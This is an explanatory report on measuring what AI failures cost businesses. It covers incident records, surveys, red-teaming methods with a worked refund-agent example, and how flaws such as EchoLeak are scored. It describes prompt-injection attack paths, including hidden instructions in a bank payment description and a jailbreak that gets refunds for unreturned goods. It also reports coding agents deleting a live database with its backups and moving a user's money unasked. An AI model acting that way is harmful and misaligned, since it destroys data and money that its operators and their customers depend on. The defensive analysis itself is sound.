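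KPMG had a similar problem in 2026, though no refund is known. It withdrew an October 2025 report on AI agents after several organisations, including the Swiss bank UBS and Transport for London, disputed its claims about them. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, checked the references and blamed AI hallucinations for the errors. Only 5 of the 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources, according to EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms*. Another 28 altered the title or other details of a real source.

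The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs a public monitor of AI incidents, recorded the harm as misinformation and damage to reputations in *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026). A damaged reputation could cost a consultancy far more than one refund, or almost nothing, and nobody outside KPMG can tell whether the report lost it any clients.

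Agents can do more immediate damage. In April 2026 one took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a mismatch in its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, according to a news article filed under the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* (2026). The volume held the live data. Railway's system accepted the command and wiped the backups too, according to Computing's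 *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

The outage lasted 30 hours, but accounts of the recovery differ. According to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026), by Ehud Halamish and Vladimir Tokarev of the data-security company Cyera, draws on a Guardian article and describes a recovery that took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old backup, with some recent records permanently lost.

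The damage is documented in hours rather than dollars, and much of it fell on PocketOS's customers. If 100 rental firms had each lost $50 an hour for 30 hours, they would have lost $150,000 in total, and PocketOS's own accounts might include none of it. The whole cost also shouldn't be attributed to AI, because a tired employee with the same access could have sent the same command, and backups that survived the deletion would have made either mistake much cheaper.

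Halamish and Tokarev collected several cases in which agents ran up bills. One agent spent $4,200 in three hours by retrying a failed operation. Three others each produced a bill of $47,000, one of them by making 2.3 million requests to a paid service in a weekend. The identical sums are suspicious, and the same story may have been counted more than once. In another case, a trading agent lost 62% of its allotted money in 17 days, but one can't tell how serious the loss was without knowing the original amount.

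They also describe an outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. An AI coding agent reportedly deleted and recreated part of a live system while troubleshooting. This put a tool that customers use to analyse their cloud spending out of service for about 13 hours. The outage was long, but most customers could manage without the tool for a day.

Accidents involving conventional software can be much larger. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Delta Air Lines put its loss at about $500 million, and the insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly.

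None of the AI failures above comes close to that. CrowdStrike had no attacker either, so that doesn't explain why the AI losses are small. The faulty update reached millions of machines almost at once, while the agent at PocketOS reached one company's data. A serious fault in a widely used AI model might do damage in many places at the same time, but a CISO budgeting for that would have to argue from the CrowdStrike case, not from past AI losses.

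### How common are AI failures?

Companies also need to know how often AI failures happen, which several surveys have estimated. In October 2026, BSI, the British standards organisation, found that three in four businesses had experienced an AI failure in the past year (Mills, 2026, *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*). Mills's article doesn't give the number of businesses surveyed or BSI's definition of a failure. If the definition includes a single wrong answer from a chatbot, three in four is surprisingly low.

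The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI systems. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that AI agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the organisations. Only 29%, or about 59 organisations, reported a measurable impact. Another 35.6% had caught a near-miss before it did material harm. The two groups add up to almost exactly 65%, so the headline figure seems to include every near-miss.

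The 29% figure is more useful for a risk register, although "measurable" might mean an hour of staff time or a lost customer. Respondents may also have missed some cases, because about 47% had no reliable list of their agents and a similar share couldn't easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days.

Kiteworks' *AI Agents* cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and the company Token Security, in which 65% of organisations had suffered at least one cybersecurity incident caused by an AI agent in the past year. Among those incidents, 61% exposed sensitive data and 43% disrupted operations. The match with the earlier 65% is a coincidence, and the two figures don't confirm each other because they measure different things. An agent acts outside its scope if it books the wrong meeting room, for example, but few people would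 call that a cybersecurity incident.

The risk consultancy Kroll found that a still higher share of businesses, 76%, had experienced a security incident involving AI applications or models in two years. IBM's comparable figure was 21%, even though every organisation in its sample had suffered a breach and might be expected to report more incidents than average. Kroll's longer period explains some of the difference but can't easily explain all of it. Even if the yearly rate were the same and no company had incidents in both years, 21% would only double to 42%. Kroll's respondents probably counted events that IBM's did not.

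Halamish and Tokarev instead searched for public reports. They gathered 7,246 records dated between September 2023 and May 2026 from incident databases, the security press, online discussions and other sources. An AI model sorted the records and the researchers reviewed the results. They verified 344 business-relevant cases of damage by AI agents. In 188 of these, an AI system harmed an organisation directly, with no outside attacker involved. Those 188 cases are under 3% of the original records, which suggests how much applying a definition can reduce a count.

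Even the smaller figure is hard to use. The article divides the incidents into three groups of 59, 22 and 137, which add up to 218 rather than 188 or 344. The largest group includes 65 deletions of data or code, 30 disruptions of services or vehicles, 23 cases of quietly corrupted information and 19 financial losses. Some entries would never reach a company's risk register. In one, a user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to close a cryptocurrency position, and it also moved about $1,446 between the user's own accounts without being asked.

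Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, when businesses were adopting coding agents widely. More agents would likely cause more accidents, and more people were also writing about agents by then. Without knowing how many agents were in use, nobody can tell whether the average agent became more or less dangerous. The researchers think leaked passwords and excessive permissions are heavily underreported.

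According to Mills, the AI Incident Database added 179 incidents between August and October 2026, and the largest category was agents acting on outside systems without permission. Its entries can contain errors from their sources. The news article in the PocketOS entry dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25, 2026", but April 25 was a Saturday. ChatAI repeats the error.

The OECD's monitor also records hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't. One entry, *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026), covers a security vendor's research on the risks of AI agents, and the OECD states that no harm occurred. The PocketOS deletion has an entry too, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Counting every entry as an incident would give a vendor's warning the same weight as a 30-hour outage. Adding the monitor's count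 to the AI Incident Database's would also count PocketOS twice.

Data breaches are better documented because the record starts with official filings. In the first half of 2026, US state agencies and the federal health department published 5,429 breach notifications. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) grouped these into 1,969 separate breaches affecting at least 343 million people. Canvas accounted for almost 80% of those people, so the number of victims is a poor measure of how often breaches happen. Excluding Canvas still leaves nearly 2,000 breaches to study.

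Court decisions provide a public record of one kind of hallucination, AI-invented material in legal filings. A database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had reached 2,041 such decisions by September 2026, according to Elite Content Marketer. These errors become public because opposing lawyers have good reason to check each other's citations and judges publish their decisions. The cases show that people keep submitting false output after years of publicity, but a shop can't use them to estimate how much its chatbot's errors will cost, since no opposing lawyer checks the answers its customers receive.

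### The $67.4 billion estimate

Business articles give a much larger figure, claiming that hallucinations cost companies $67.4 billion worldwide in 2024. That would equal the cost of about 13,500 data breaches at the average IBM reports. *The Hidden Cost Crisis*, a May 2025 article by the technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack, credits the figure to AllAboutAI, a website about AI tools, as does the marketing agency Four Dots.

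Later articles credit the estimate to other sources. Malay Parekh's *$67.4 Billion in Losses Shows the Cost of Trusting AI Without Oversight* credits Four Dots. UD's *What Is AI Hallucination?* (2026), a guide for business owners in Hong Kong, credits an analysis by the company Suprmind. By August 2026 the estimate had appeared in an accountancy magazine, where Ghani attributed a rounded $67 billion to "multiple studies". A reader could easily think that several researchers had measured the same thing.

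The total can be traced back to AllAboutAI but no further. No known survey, set of company accounts or list of incidents supports it, so it shouldn't appear in a budget request. UD explains that the figure includes bad decisions, legal disputes, complaints, damaged reputations and the time employees spend checking AI output, but that list doesn't show how the total was calculated. Four Dots itself observes that most organisations have no structured way to measure what these errors cost them, so it is hard to see how anyone could have added up the costs.

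In a 2025 survey of 975 senior executives by the accounting firm EY, 99% reported financial losses related to AI, averaging $4.4 million per affected company, according to the software firm Appinventiv. Unlike the $67.4 billion figure, this one has a known sample. But "AI-related" losses could include regulatory fines or biased decisions as well as false answers, and executives were estimating costs that few companies track. EY's average is not directly comparable to IBM's $4.99 million, because it covers a company's total losses from AI, while IBM's figure is the cost of a single breach.

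Time spent correcting AI output may be the easiest of these costs for a company to measure. Parekh reports that employees lost 37% of the time they had saved with AI tools to correcting, clarifying or rewriting poor output. At that rate, a team that saved 100 hours a month would spend 37 of them on repairs, for a net saving of 63 hours. At $50 an hour, the repairs would cost $1,850 a month. That is more than the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay, but the company's accounts would show it as ordinary wages and no incident database would record it.

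## How does red teaming turn an AI weakness into a specific business risk?

A company with no record of AI losses can use red teaming, in which authorised people or programs try to make a system fail under controlled conditions, as a real attacker or user might. Security departments have long tested ordinary software this way, but written procedures for AI are recent. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, released its first guide to red teaming generative AI in January 2025. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, sets out fifteen steps. OWASP's later manual, released for public comment in mid-2026, has eight phases, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it.

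These procedures divide the work differently but follow much the same order. The testers and the system's owner agree which harms matter, then work out how somebody could cause them. The testers try each method many times and record how often it works and what happens. Then the company fixes the system and tests it again.

### Choosing the harm before the attack

Suppose the shop replaces its unreliable chatbot with an agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can issue refunds of up to $200 without human approval. The head of customer service is responsible for it.

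Before anyone writes an attack, the red team asks her what would hurt the business. She worries most about refunds for goods that were never returned, and she also wants to know how often the agent misstates the returns policy. AISI Japan likewise recommends that testers first write risk scenarios, based on how the system works, how people use it and what information it must protect, and only then look for attacks that fit. A team that starts from a downloaded collection of jailbreaks will mostly learn which jailbreaks work, and may never test whether the agent refunds goods that weren't returned.

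The same weakness can be serious in one product and barely matter in another. Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 generative AI products by January 2025, gives the example of one model used for both creative writing and summarising patients' medical records. An invented detail might improve a short story, but in a medical record it could affect someone's treatment.

Next, the team lists who might cause the harm. A fraudster is the obvious candidate, but a customer who honestly misremembers when she bought a coat might also get a refund she isn't owed, and an impatient one might keep arguing until the agent gives in. The team includes ordinary users because they contact the shop every day, while a criminal may never do so.

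The team then maps what the agent can read and do. They ask who could have written each piece of text that reaches the model, such as a customer's message, an attached receipt or a courier's delivery note. They also ask what would stop the agent from taking each action at the wrong time.

In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) describes how Inti De Ceukelaire, a researcher at the security company Intigriti, earned over $50,000 in bug bounties by testing customer-service chatbots over a few weekends. Companies pay these bounties to outsiders who report flaws. Many chatbots will email customers a transcript of their conversation. Some didn't properly check who was asking, so De Ceukelaire could make a company send a fraudulent email to somebody else from its own support address. Testers who looked only at the chatbots' answers would have missed this.

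### Following the path to the money

An abuse path is the full chain from a person's first action, through a weakness in the system, to a specific harm to the business. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe one that their company, Blue41, found at a bank with more than 20 million customers. An attacker transfers €0.02 to a customer and hides instructions in the payment description. When the customer later asks the bank's AI assistant to list recent transactions, the assistant reads the description, follows the instructions and shows the customer a convincing phishing message inside the bank's app.

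The attacker needs two cents and no access to the customer's phone. Blue41 sells this kind of testing and its attack was a demonstration, so the case shows a possible route to fraud but isn't evidence that any customer lost money. Still, a bank manager can follow each step and see where to stop the attack.

The shop's red team might write this path for the refund agent:

1. A customer with an ordinary account buys a jacket and keeps it.
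2. He sends the agent a message that makes it disregard the returns policy.
3. The agent requests a refund without checking that the jacket has come back.
4. The payment system trusts the agent and pays.
5. The shop loses the jacket and the money.

The message in step 2 is a jailbreak. If the testers had stopped there, they would have reported only that a user can jailbreak the model, and the head of customer service might reasonably have asked why she should care. She can see from the whole attack path who could carry it out, what the shop would lose and which system would pay out.

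Reporting only that a model can be jailbroken does little to distinguish one company's model from another's. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents through material the agents read. At least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 models. The success rate differed sharply between models, but a CISO who reports only that an attack is possible is describing a problem shared by every company using these models.

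Nobody seems to have tested which kind of report wins more money from a budget committee. Bug bounties are a rough guide to what companies will pay for, and they favour demonstrated consequences. OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty in March for safety problems in its products, including hidden instructions that make a user's agent leak data or do something harmful. It excludes jailbreaks, such as those that only make a model use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find online. Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in one of its main products, but excludes jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that hallucinations are also excluded.

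Despite these exclusions, the companies still recognise that jailbreaks can be harmful. OpenAI runs separate private bounties for certain dangerous content, and Google asks people to report content problems through its products. A bounty works best for a flaw that staff can confirm and fix, and a shop's budget committee similarly prefers to spend money on such flaws.

Live demonstrations may also help. A security specialist at Scale AI, which sells red teaming, ran exercises with members of the US Congress, the UK Parliament and NATO, and wrote that such events "made abstract threats concrete". This is one seller's impression, unsupported by any measurement of whether the audience changed its plans or spending.

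### How Microsoft describes a finding

Microsoft's red team breaks each finding into five parts: the system, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques the actor uses, the weakness that lets them work, and the impact. For example, a scammer might target an assistant that summarises email by sending a message with hidden instructions. The assistant can't reliably distinguish instructions from ordinary text, so it puts a malicious link in its summary. If the person clicks the link, the impact could be that it installs malicious software or sends private data to the scammer.

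The scheme also covers failures without an attacker, because the actor can be someone who means no harm. Two of Microsoft's cases show how much this matters, and the refund agent is a similar case.

| | Video-processing service | Chatbot | Refund agent (imaginary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Malicious user | Person in distress | Dishonest customer |
| Technique | Uploads a specially made video | Describes their troubles over several messages | Sends a manipulative message |
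| Weakness | Outdated software component | Inadequate safety training | Payment system trusts the agent |
| Impact | Access to internal systems | Possible harm to the person's mental health | Refunds for goods never returned |

The video service used AI, but its flaw was conventional. An old component for handling video files could let an attacker use the service to reach the company's internal systems. The service's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. A security department would know how to describe this risk, who should fix it and how to check the repair, even if it knew little about AI.

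The chatbot case is harder to turn into a budget request because there was no attacker to block or component to replace. The testers played people in distress, for example someone grieving or considering self-harm, and examined the replies. Somebody had to judge whether each reply could make the person worse, which takes knowledge of psychology as well as software. The possible harm is more serious than a few improper refunds, but a company may not know how many of its users are in distress or how a bad reply would affect them. Microsoft's team found that such harms were widespread and difficult to measure.

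The team also reports that simple attacks often work, so a company needn't wait for testers who can use the mathematical methods in academic papers. Automated tools can cover far more cases than people can, but people still have to decide which harms matter and judge unclear cases. The team distinguishes red teaming from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for comparing models. Benchmarks test for harms that somebody has already thought of, while red teamers exploring a new product may find unexpected ones.

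Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* similarly warns against testing only the model. Attackers still target the surrounding software, which companies often leave untested to save money. One person Forrester interviewed suggested assessing the same controls as for any software. Those checks would have caught Microsoft's video flaw but not the problem with the chatbot's replies.

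### Three refunds in fifty trials

To test the refund path, the shop needs a copy of the agent that behaves like the real one. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends using the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions as the live system, and sending attacks through the same filters. It also advises testers to check first that the controls work in normal use. If the agent already refunds unreturned jackets to anyone who asks, an attack that gets the same refund doesn't reveal a new weakness.

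The testers must also agree on what counts as success. Here they can check whether the test payment system issued a refund. The agent's own messages are less reliable, because it might report a refund that it never made.

The team sends the manipulative message 50 times, each in a new conversation, and the payment system issues 3 refunds, so the attack success rate is 6%. With only 50 trials, luck could have made the result higher or lower than the true rate.

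The standard Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with three refunds in 50 trials. If the attack really worked 1.25% of the time, only about one such test in forty would produce three or more refunds. If it really worked 16.5% of the time, three or fewer would be about as rare. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 1% to 17%, so the attack could be anything from a nuisance that most people would give up on to one that works about one time in six.

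Suppose a tester keeps trying until the attack works, then brings the head of customer service a screenshot of one refund. The screenshot proves that the attack can work, which may be enough to justify a proper test. It doesn't show how often the attack works, because the refund could have come on the first attempt or the five-hundredth. Even if the tester made only one attempt and it succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 2.5% to 100%.

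A test with no failures does not prove that the true failure rate is zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends reporting the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result. The rule of three approximates this rate by dividing 3 by the number of trials. If 50 trials produced no refunds, a true rate of up to about 6% would still be plausible, at 95% confidence.

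Detecting rare harms requires much larger tests. If a model fails once in 1,000 trials, a test with 520 independent prompts will find no failures 59% of the time, by Kaur's calculation. A clean result on 520 prompts is still good evidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. A shop could learn a lot about common mistakes from a test of that size, but very little about a one-in-a-million disclosure of a customer's address.

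### When fifty trials are fewer than they look

The interval assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers tried five versions of the message ten times each, and all three refunds came from the same version. That version worked 3 times out of 10, and the others never worked. A fraudster who finds the version that works will reuse it, so the 6% average understates the danger from that person.

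Similar prompts also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. For prompts in groups of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between results within each group, Kaur's formula makes 50 trials equivalent to about 26 independent ones. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, warns that a large number of findings may be one attack repeated. A manager who sees "4,000 successful attacks" in a report should ask how many of them are different.

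When a skilled human tester sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, Kaur counts them all as one trial. To repeat the trial, another tester would have to start again without knowing what the first had learned. Treating the messages as a hundred independent trials would make the result look far more precise than it is.

The success rate also depends on choices that a short summary may omit. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that two teams can report an "attack success rate" but measure different things. One might count the share of single attempts that work, while another tries each attack many times and counts it as a success if any attempt works. The teams may also pursue different goals or use different judges to decide whether a reply was harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging one medical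 treatment by how many patients survive two years and another by how many survive three.

The difference matters to the shop because a customer can send more than one message. If each attempt independently had a 6% chance of getting a refund, a fraudster who tried 20 times would have a 71% chance of getting at least one. At a true rate of 1%, that chance would be 18%, and at 17% it would be 98%.

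Attempts are rarely independent, so these figures may be too high. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, almost all the attacks would have succeeded well before then, but some evidently kept failing. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%, and in a restricted coding environment the attack failed all 200 times. The shop therefore can't apply a rate from another company's test to its own agent.

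OpenAI's bounty requires a hijack to work at least half the time, so an attack with a 6% success rate wouldn't qualify. That threshold helps staff confirm reports quickly, but it would be a poor one for the shop because its customers can try an attack as often as they like.

An average can also hide the attacks that matter most. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, testers tried to make an agent powered by an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet do five things it shouldn't. The average success rate was 57%, rising to 80% when they made 25 attempts at each task. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. The file theft succeeded less often, but it would hurt a company more than several harmless emails. A third task, running a malicious program, was dangerous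 and likely to succeed.

The shop's testers should therefore count the successful trials and record what happened in each one. For a refund, that includes the amount, whether anyone received an alert, and whether the shop could still have stopped the payment. OWASP allows a company to accept an attack that works if staff would detect it and respond in time. It also warns against dismissing a severe outcome only because it was rare in testing.

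### Measuring hallucinations

The head of customer service also wants to know how often the agent misstates the returns policy. This needs a different test, because the customers aren't trying to trick the agent. The team picks 1,000 questions at random from the shop's past conversations, removes personal details and has the agent answer each question. Two employees then compare each answer with the written policy.

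If they find 5 wrong answers, the estimated error rate is 0.5%, the same as the old chatbot's, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 1.2%. At 40,000 questions a month, that interval corresponds to about 65 to 465 wrong answers. Unlike the attack success rate, this monthly estimate reflects how often the situation arises, because the shop knows how many questions its customers ask.

The employees should also record the likely consequence of each error. If the agent tells customers they have longer to return a coat than they do, the shop may have to pay extra refunds. If it tells them they have less time, some will keep coats they could have returned, and the shop may lose their goodwill without learning why. OWASP suggests considering whether a misleading answer would be legally binding, such as a price quoted by a car dealer's chatbot. Air Canada would have benefited from considering this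 before Jake Moffatt raised the question.

The test questions should come from real customers wherever possible. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of similarity in wording, prompts within the collections scored about 0.18 against each other but less than 0.06 against the real queries. Attack prompts are meant to differ from everyday questions. But a low failure rate on one kind of question doesn't guarantee a low rate on another, so a general-knowledge quiz would be a poor test of an agent that mostly answers questions about coats.

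A company can easily buy a red-team exercise that doesn't test for hallucinations. OWASP calls checking whether a model's answers are correct "model performance validation" and treats it as separate from security testing. The distinction makes sense for specialists, but it means the head of customer service should make sure somebody does both.

### Reporting and repairing the fault

Forrester advises companies to run prompts many times and report risk as a probability. The shop's entry might read: "A customer with an ordinary account can obtain a refund without returning the goods. The attack worked in 3 of 50 trials (6%, 95% interval 1% to 17%) on the version in use on 3 November. We did not test attached files." The shop can then give the finding a severity score and estimate its cost.

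That entry is short enough for a risk register and shows what the number refers to. It also needs an owner. Under AISI Japan's procedure, the red team writes up the results, and the managers responsible for the system produce the final report, present it to senior management if necessary, and plan the improvements. Similarly, Microsoft's red team identifies risks and its product teams develop the fixes. This makes it harder for the people who run the system to treat the finding as someone else's responsibility.

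One possible repair is to give the agent firmer instructions about refunds. This is cheap, but the attack worked by making the agent disregard its instructions, and OWASP warns that controls which exist only in a model's instructions won't hold against prompt injection. A stronger repair is to make the payment system refuse any refund unless the warehouse has scanned the returned goods, so that the customer won't get the money even if the message still deceives the agent.

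The shop would then need another way to handle exceptions, such as parcels that never arrived. It might send those cases to an employee for approval. OWASP recommends testing this human check too, because an attacker may invent an emergency, and an employee who approves hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

Suppose the repair changes only the agent's instructions, and the testers then get no refunds in 50 trials. The drop from three in the first 50 could be luck. If the repair had no effect and three of the 100 attempts succeeded, all three would fall in the first 50 about 12% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is now below 1%, the team would need 299 independent trials without a refund.

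The change to the payment system is easier to check, which is one practical reason to put important limits outside the model. Testers can bypass the model and send requests directly to the payment system, as OWASP recommends. Ordinary software should give the same result each time, so varied cases (a returned jacket, an unreturned one, an order that doesn't exist) matter more than hundreds of repetitions.

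In 2025, Forrester put the price of red teaming at between $25,000 for basic automated testing and $200,000 for an assessment of the whole system. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project publishes criteria for choosing a supplier. A shop whose agent can only issue small refunds might do better to spend the money on the payment check, then run a short test itself.

### What the shop still doesn't know

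The attack has a 6% chance of working each time somebody tries it. If ten customers each try once in a year, the shop can expect less than one improper refund. If 10,000 do, it can expect about 600. The trials don't measure how many customers will try the attack, so the shop can't use them to choose between these estimates.

OWASP advises testers to assume that attackers already know the attacks, and to rate the likelihood as high if outsiders can send messages directly to the system. That is a reasonable precaution, but a "high" rating doesn't give the number of attempts per year. The shop could search its records for suspicious messages, although it would probably miss some. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks on AI systems that might help.

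The shop also knows little about the attacks it didn't test. Its testers sent only single messages, but an agent that resists one manipulative message may give in after ten. They also didn't test attached receipts, where a fraudster could hide instructions. OWASP says a report should list untested threats and treat the gaps as findings. Otherwise a manager may assume that an untested threat poses no risk.

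Even a careful red-teaming result may no longer apply if the shop changes its model. In CAISI's contest, attacks that succeeded against the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but the reverse wasn't true. If the shop moves to a cheaper model that is easier to manipulate, its old attacks will probably still be useful as tests.

A model that resists old attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. In CAISI's tests, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted existing attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them worked only 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed attacks specifically for the updated model, and the best one worked 81% of the time.

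## How are AI weaknesses ranked against ordinary software flaws?

A weakness that a red team finds in an AI agent joins a queue of other flaws waiting to be fixed. A large company may know of thousands of flaws in its software and have too few people to fix them all at once, so its security team has to decide which to fix first. Many teams start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10.

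### What a CVSS score measures

The non-profit organisation FIRST maintains the scoring system and describes its current form in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*. The base score covers qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and for every user. Some of these concern how hard the attack is, such as whether the attacker needs an account or needs the victim to click on something. The others concern damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 4.0 has six damage ratings, according to the security company Sophos, because assessors rate these three kinds of damage separately for the flawed system and for any other systems the attack reaches.

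CVSS scores of 9.0 or higher count as Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, and anything lower as Low. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes scores for the flaws in the public CVE catalogue, which gives each known flaw an ID number. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS is "not a measure of risk". A flaw scoring 9.8 on a test machine that holds no data may matter less to a company than one scoring 7.0 on its payroll server.

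CVSS also has metrics for whether attackers are using a flaw and how much the affected system matters to an organisation. But NVD supplies only the base metrics, so each company must add the rest itself. If it doesn't, the formula uses the worst-case value for both. The score does not include the cost of the repair.

### Two scores for EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot could later follow them and leak company data without the employee clicking on anything. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) lists chat histories, documents and files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, among the data at risk. There was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

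Microsoft and NVD scored CVE-2025-32711 differently, using the older CVSS 3.1. GCVE's copy of the public record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), contains both sets of ratings.

| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of attack | Low | Low |
| Account or user action needed | No | No |
| Damage beyond the flawed component ("scope") | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
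| Availability | None | None |
| Score | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) |

Two disagreements account for the whole gap. Under the version 3.1 formula, changing NVD's scope rating raises its score from 7.5 to 8.6, and then adding a low integrity impact raises it to 9.3.

Neither organisation published its reasons. Perhaps Microsoft treated Copilot and the files it reads as separate components, while NVD treated them as one product. NVD may also have counted only the leak, whereas Microsoft may have reasoned that an attacker who can give Copilot commands has interfered with how it works. Microsoft's scope rating seems easier to defend, because the fault was in Copilot and the secrets were elsewhere. NVD assumes the worst when a supplier withholds details, but that would have raised its score, so it doesn't explain why NVD scored the flaw lower.

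The difference could matter to a company that fixes Critical flaws within a week and High ones within a month. It mattered little here, because Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, the month before the record appeared, and customers had nothing to install. Customers could still reduce the damage from the next such flaw by limiting which files Copilot can read, but they won't do that because of a CVSS score for a flaw that is already fixed.

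The same record includes an estimate from a separate system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, of the chance that someone will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026 the estimate for EchoLeak was about 7%, higher than for 94% of flaws. Any such attempt should fail, since Microsoft had fixed the flaw eighteen months earlier. A security team that sorted its work by this estimate would therefore put EchoLeak ahead of most other flaws, even though it needs no further repair.

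### Where CVSS fits AI badly

CVSS does not account for how often an attack succeeds. In version 3.1, an assessor can rate an attack's complexity only as low or high. Rating EchoLeak's complexity as high instead of low would cut Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 7.5, whether the attack worked half the time or once in a hundred attempts. This method suits ordinary software, where an attack that meets the right conditions will usually work again, better than it suits language models, where an attacker who fails can often just resend the message.

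False advice and offensive output are even harder to rank alongside software flaws. According to NVD, a flaw belongs in the CVE catalogue only if it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. When a chatbot invents a returns policy, it arguably affects none of these, so the flaw will probably never get a CVE number or a score. A team that works only from the catalogue will miss the problem, even if the shop pays many refunds because of it.

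The damage from an AI flaw also depends heavily on what the company lets the system do. A Copilot flaw exposes much more at a company where every employee can open the salary files than at one with strict permissions, yet both start from the same CVSS base score. Companies can correct for this with the environmental metrics, so the criticism applies less to CVSS than to companies that use the published score without adjusting it.

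Even counting the flaws is difficult. The public catalogue of software weaknesses now has a class for prompt injection, and GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 recorded flaws under it, including one in the programming platform GitLab from October 2026. EchoLeak, the best-known example, isn't among them because Microsoft filed it under an older, broader class of injection flaws, so a CISO who searched only the new class would miss it.

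### A formula for agents

OWASP has tried to adapt CVSS to agents. Version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System, or AIVSS, appeared in March 2026. OWASP starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and adds an amount for the agent's capabilities:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

An assessor rates each of the ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1: the agent's autonomy, tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, ability to change identity, links to other agents, and ability to modify itself. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or missing safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones that the company has tested.

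In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate results. The flaw scores 2.1 on CVSS, 7.9 below the maximum. The assistant's ten factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0. With no safeguards, the final score is 7.1, which raises the flaw's rating from Low to High.

In such a case, OWASP advises restricting the agent before spending effort on the underlying flaw. For example, if the company removed the assistant's long-term memory, the factors would total 5.5 and the score would fall to 6.3, or Medium. This advice is useful because the company controls the agent's restrictions but may need the supplier to repair the model.

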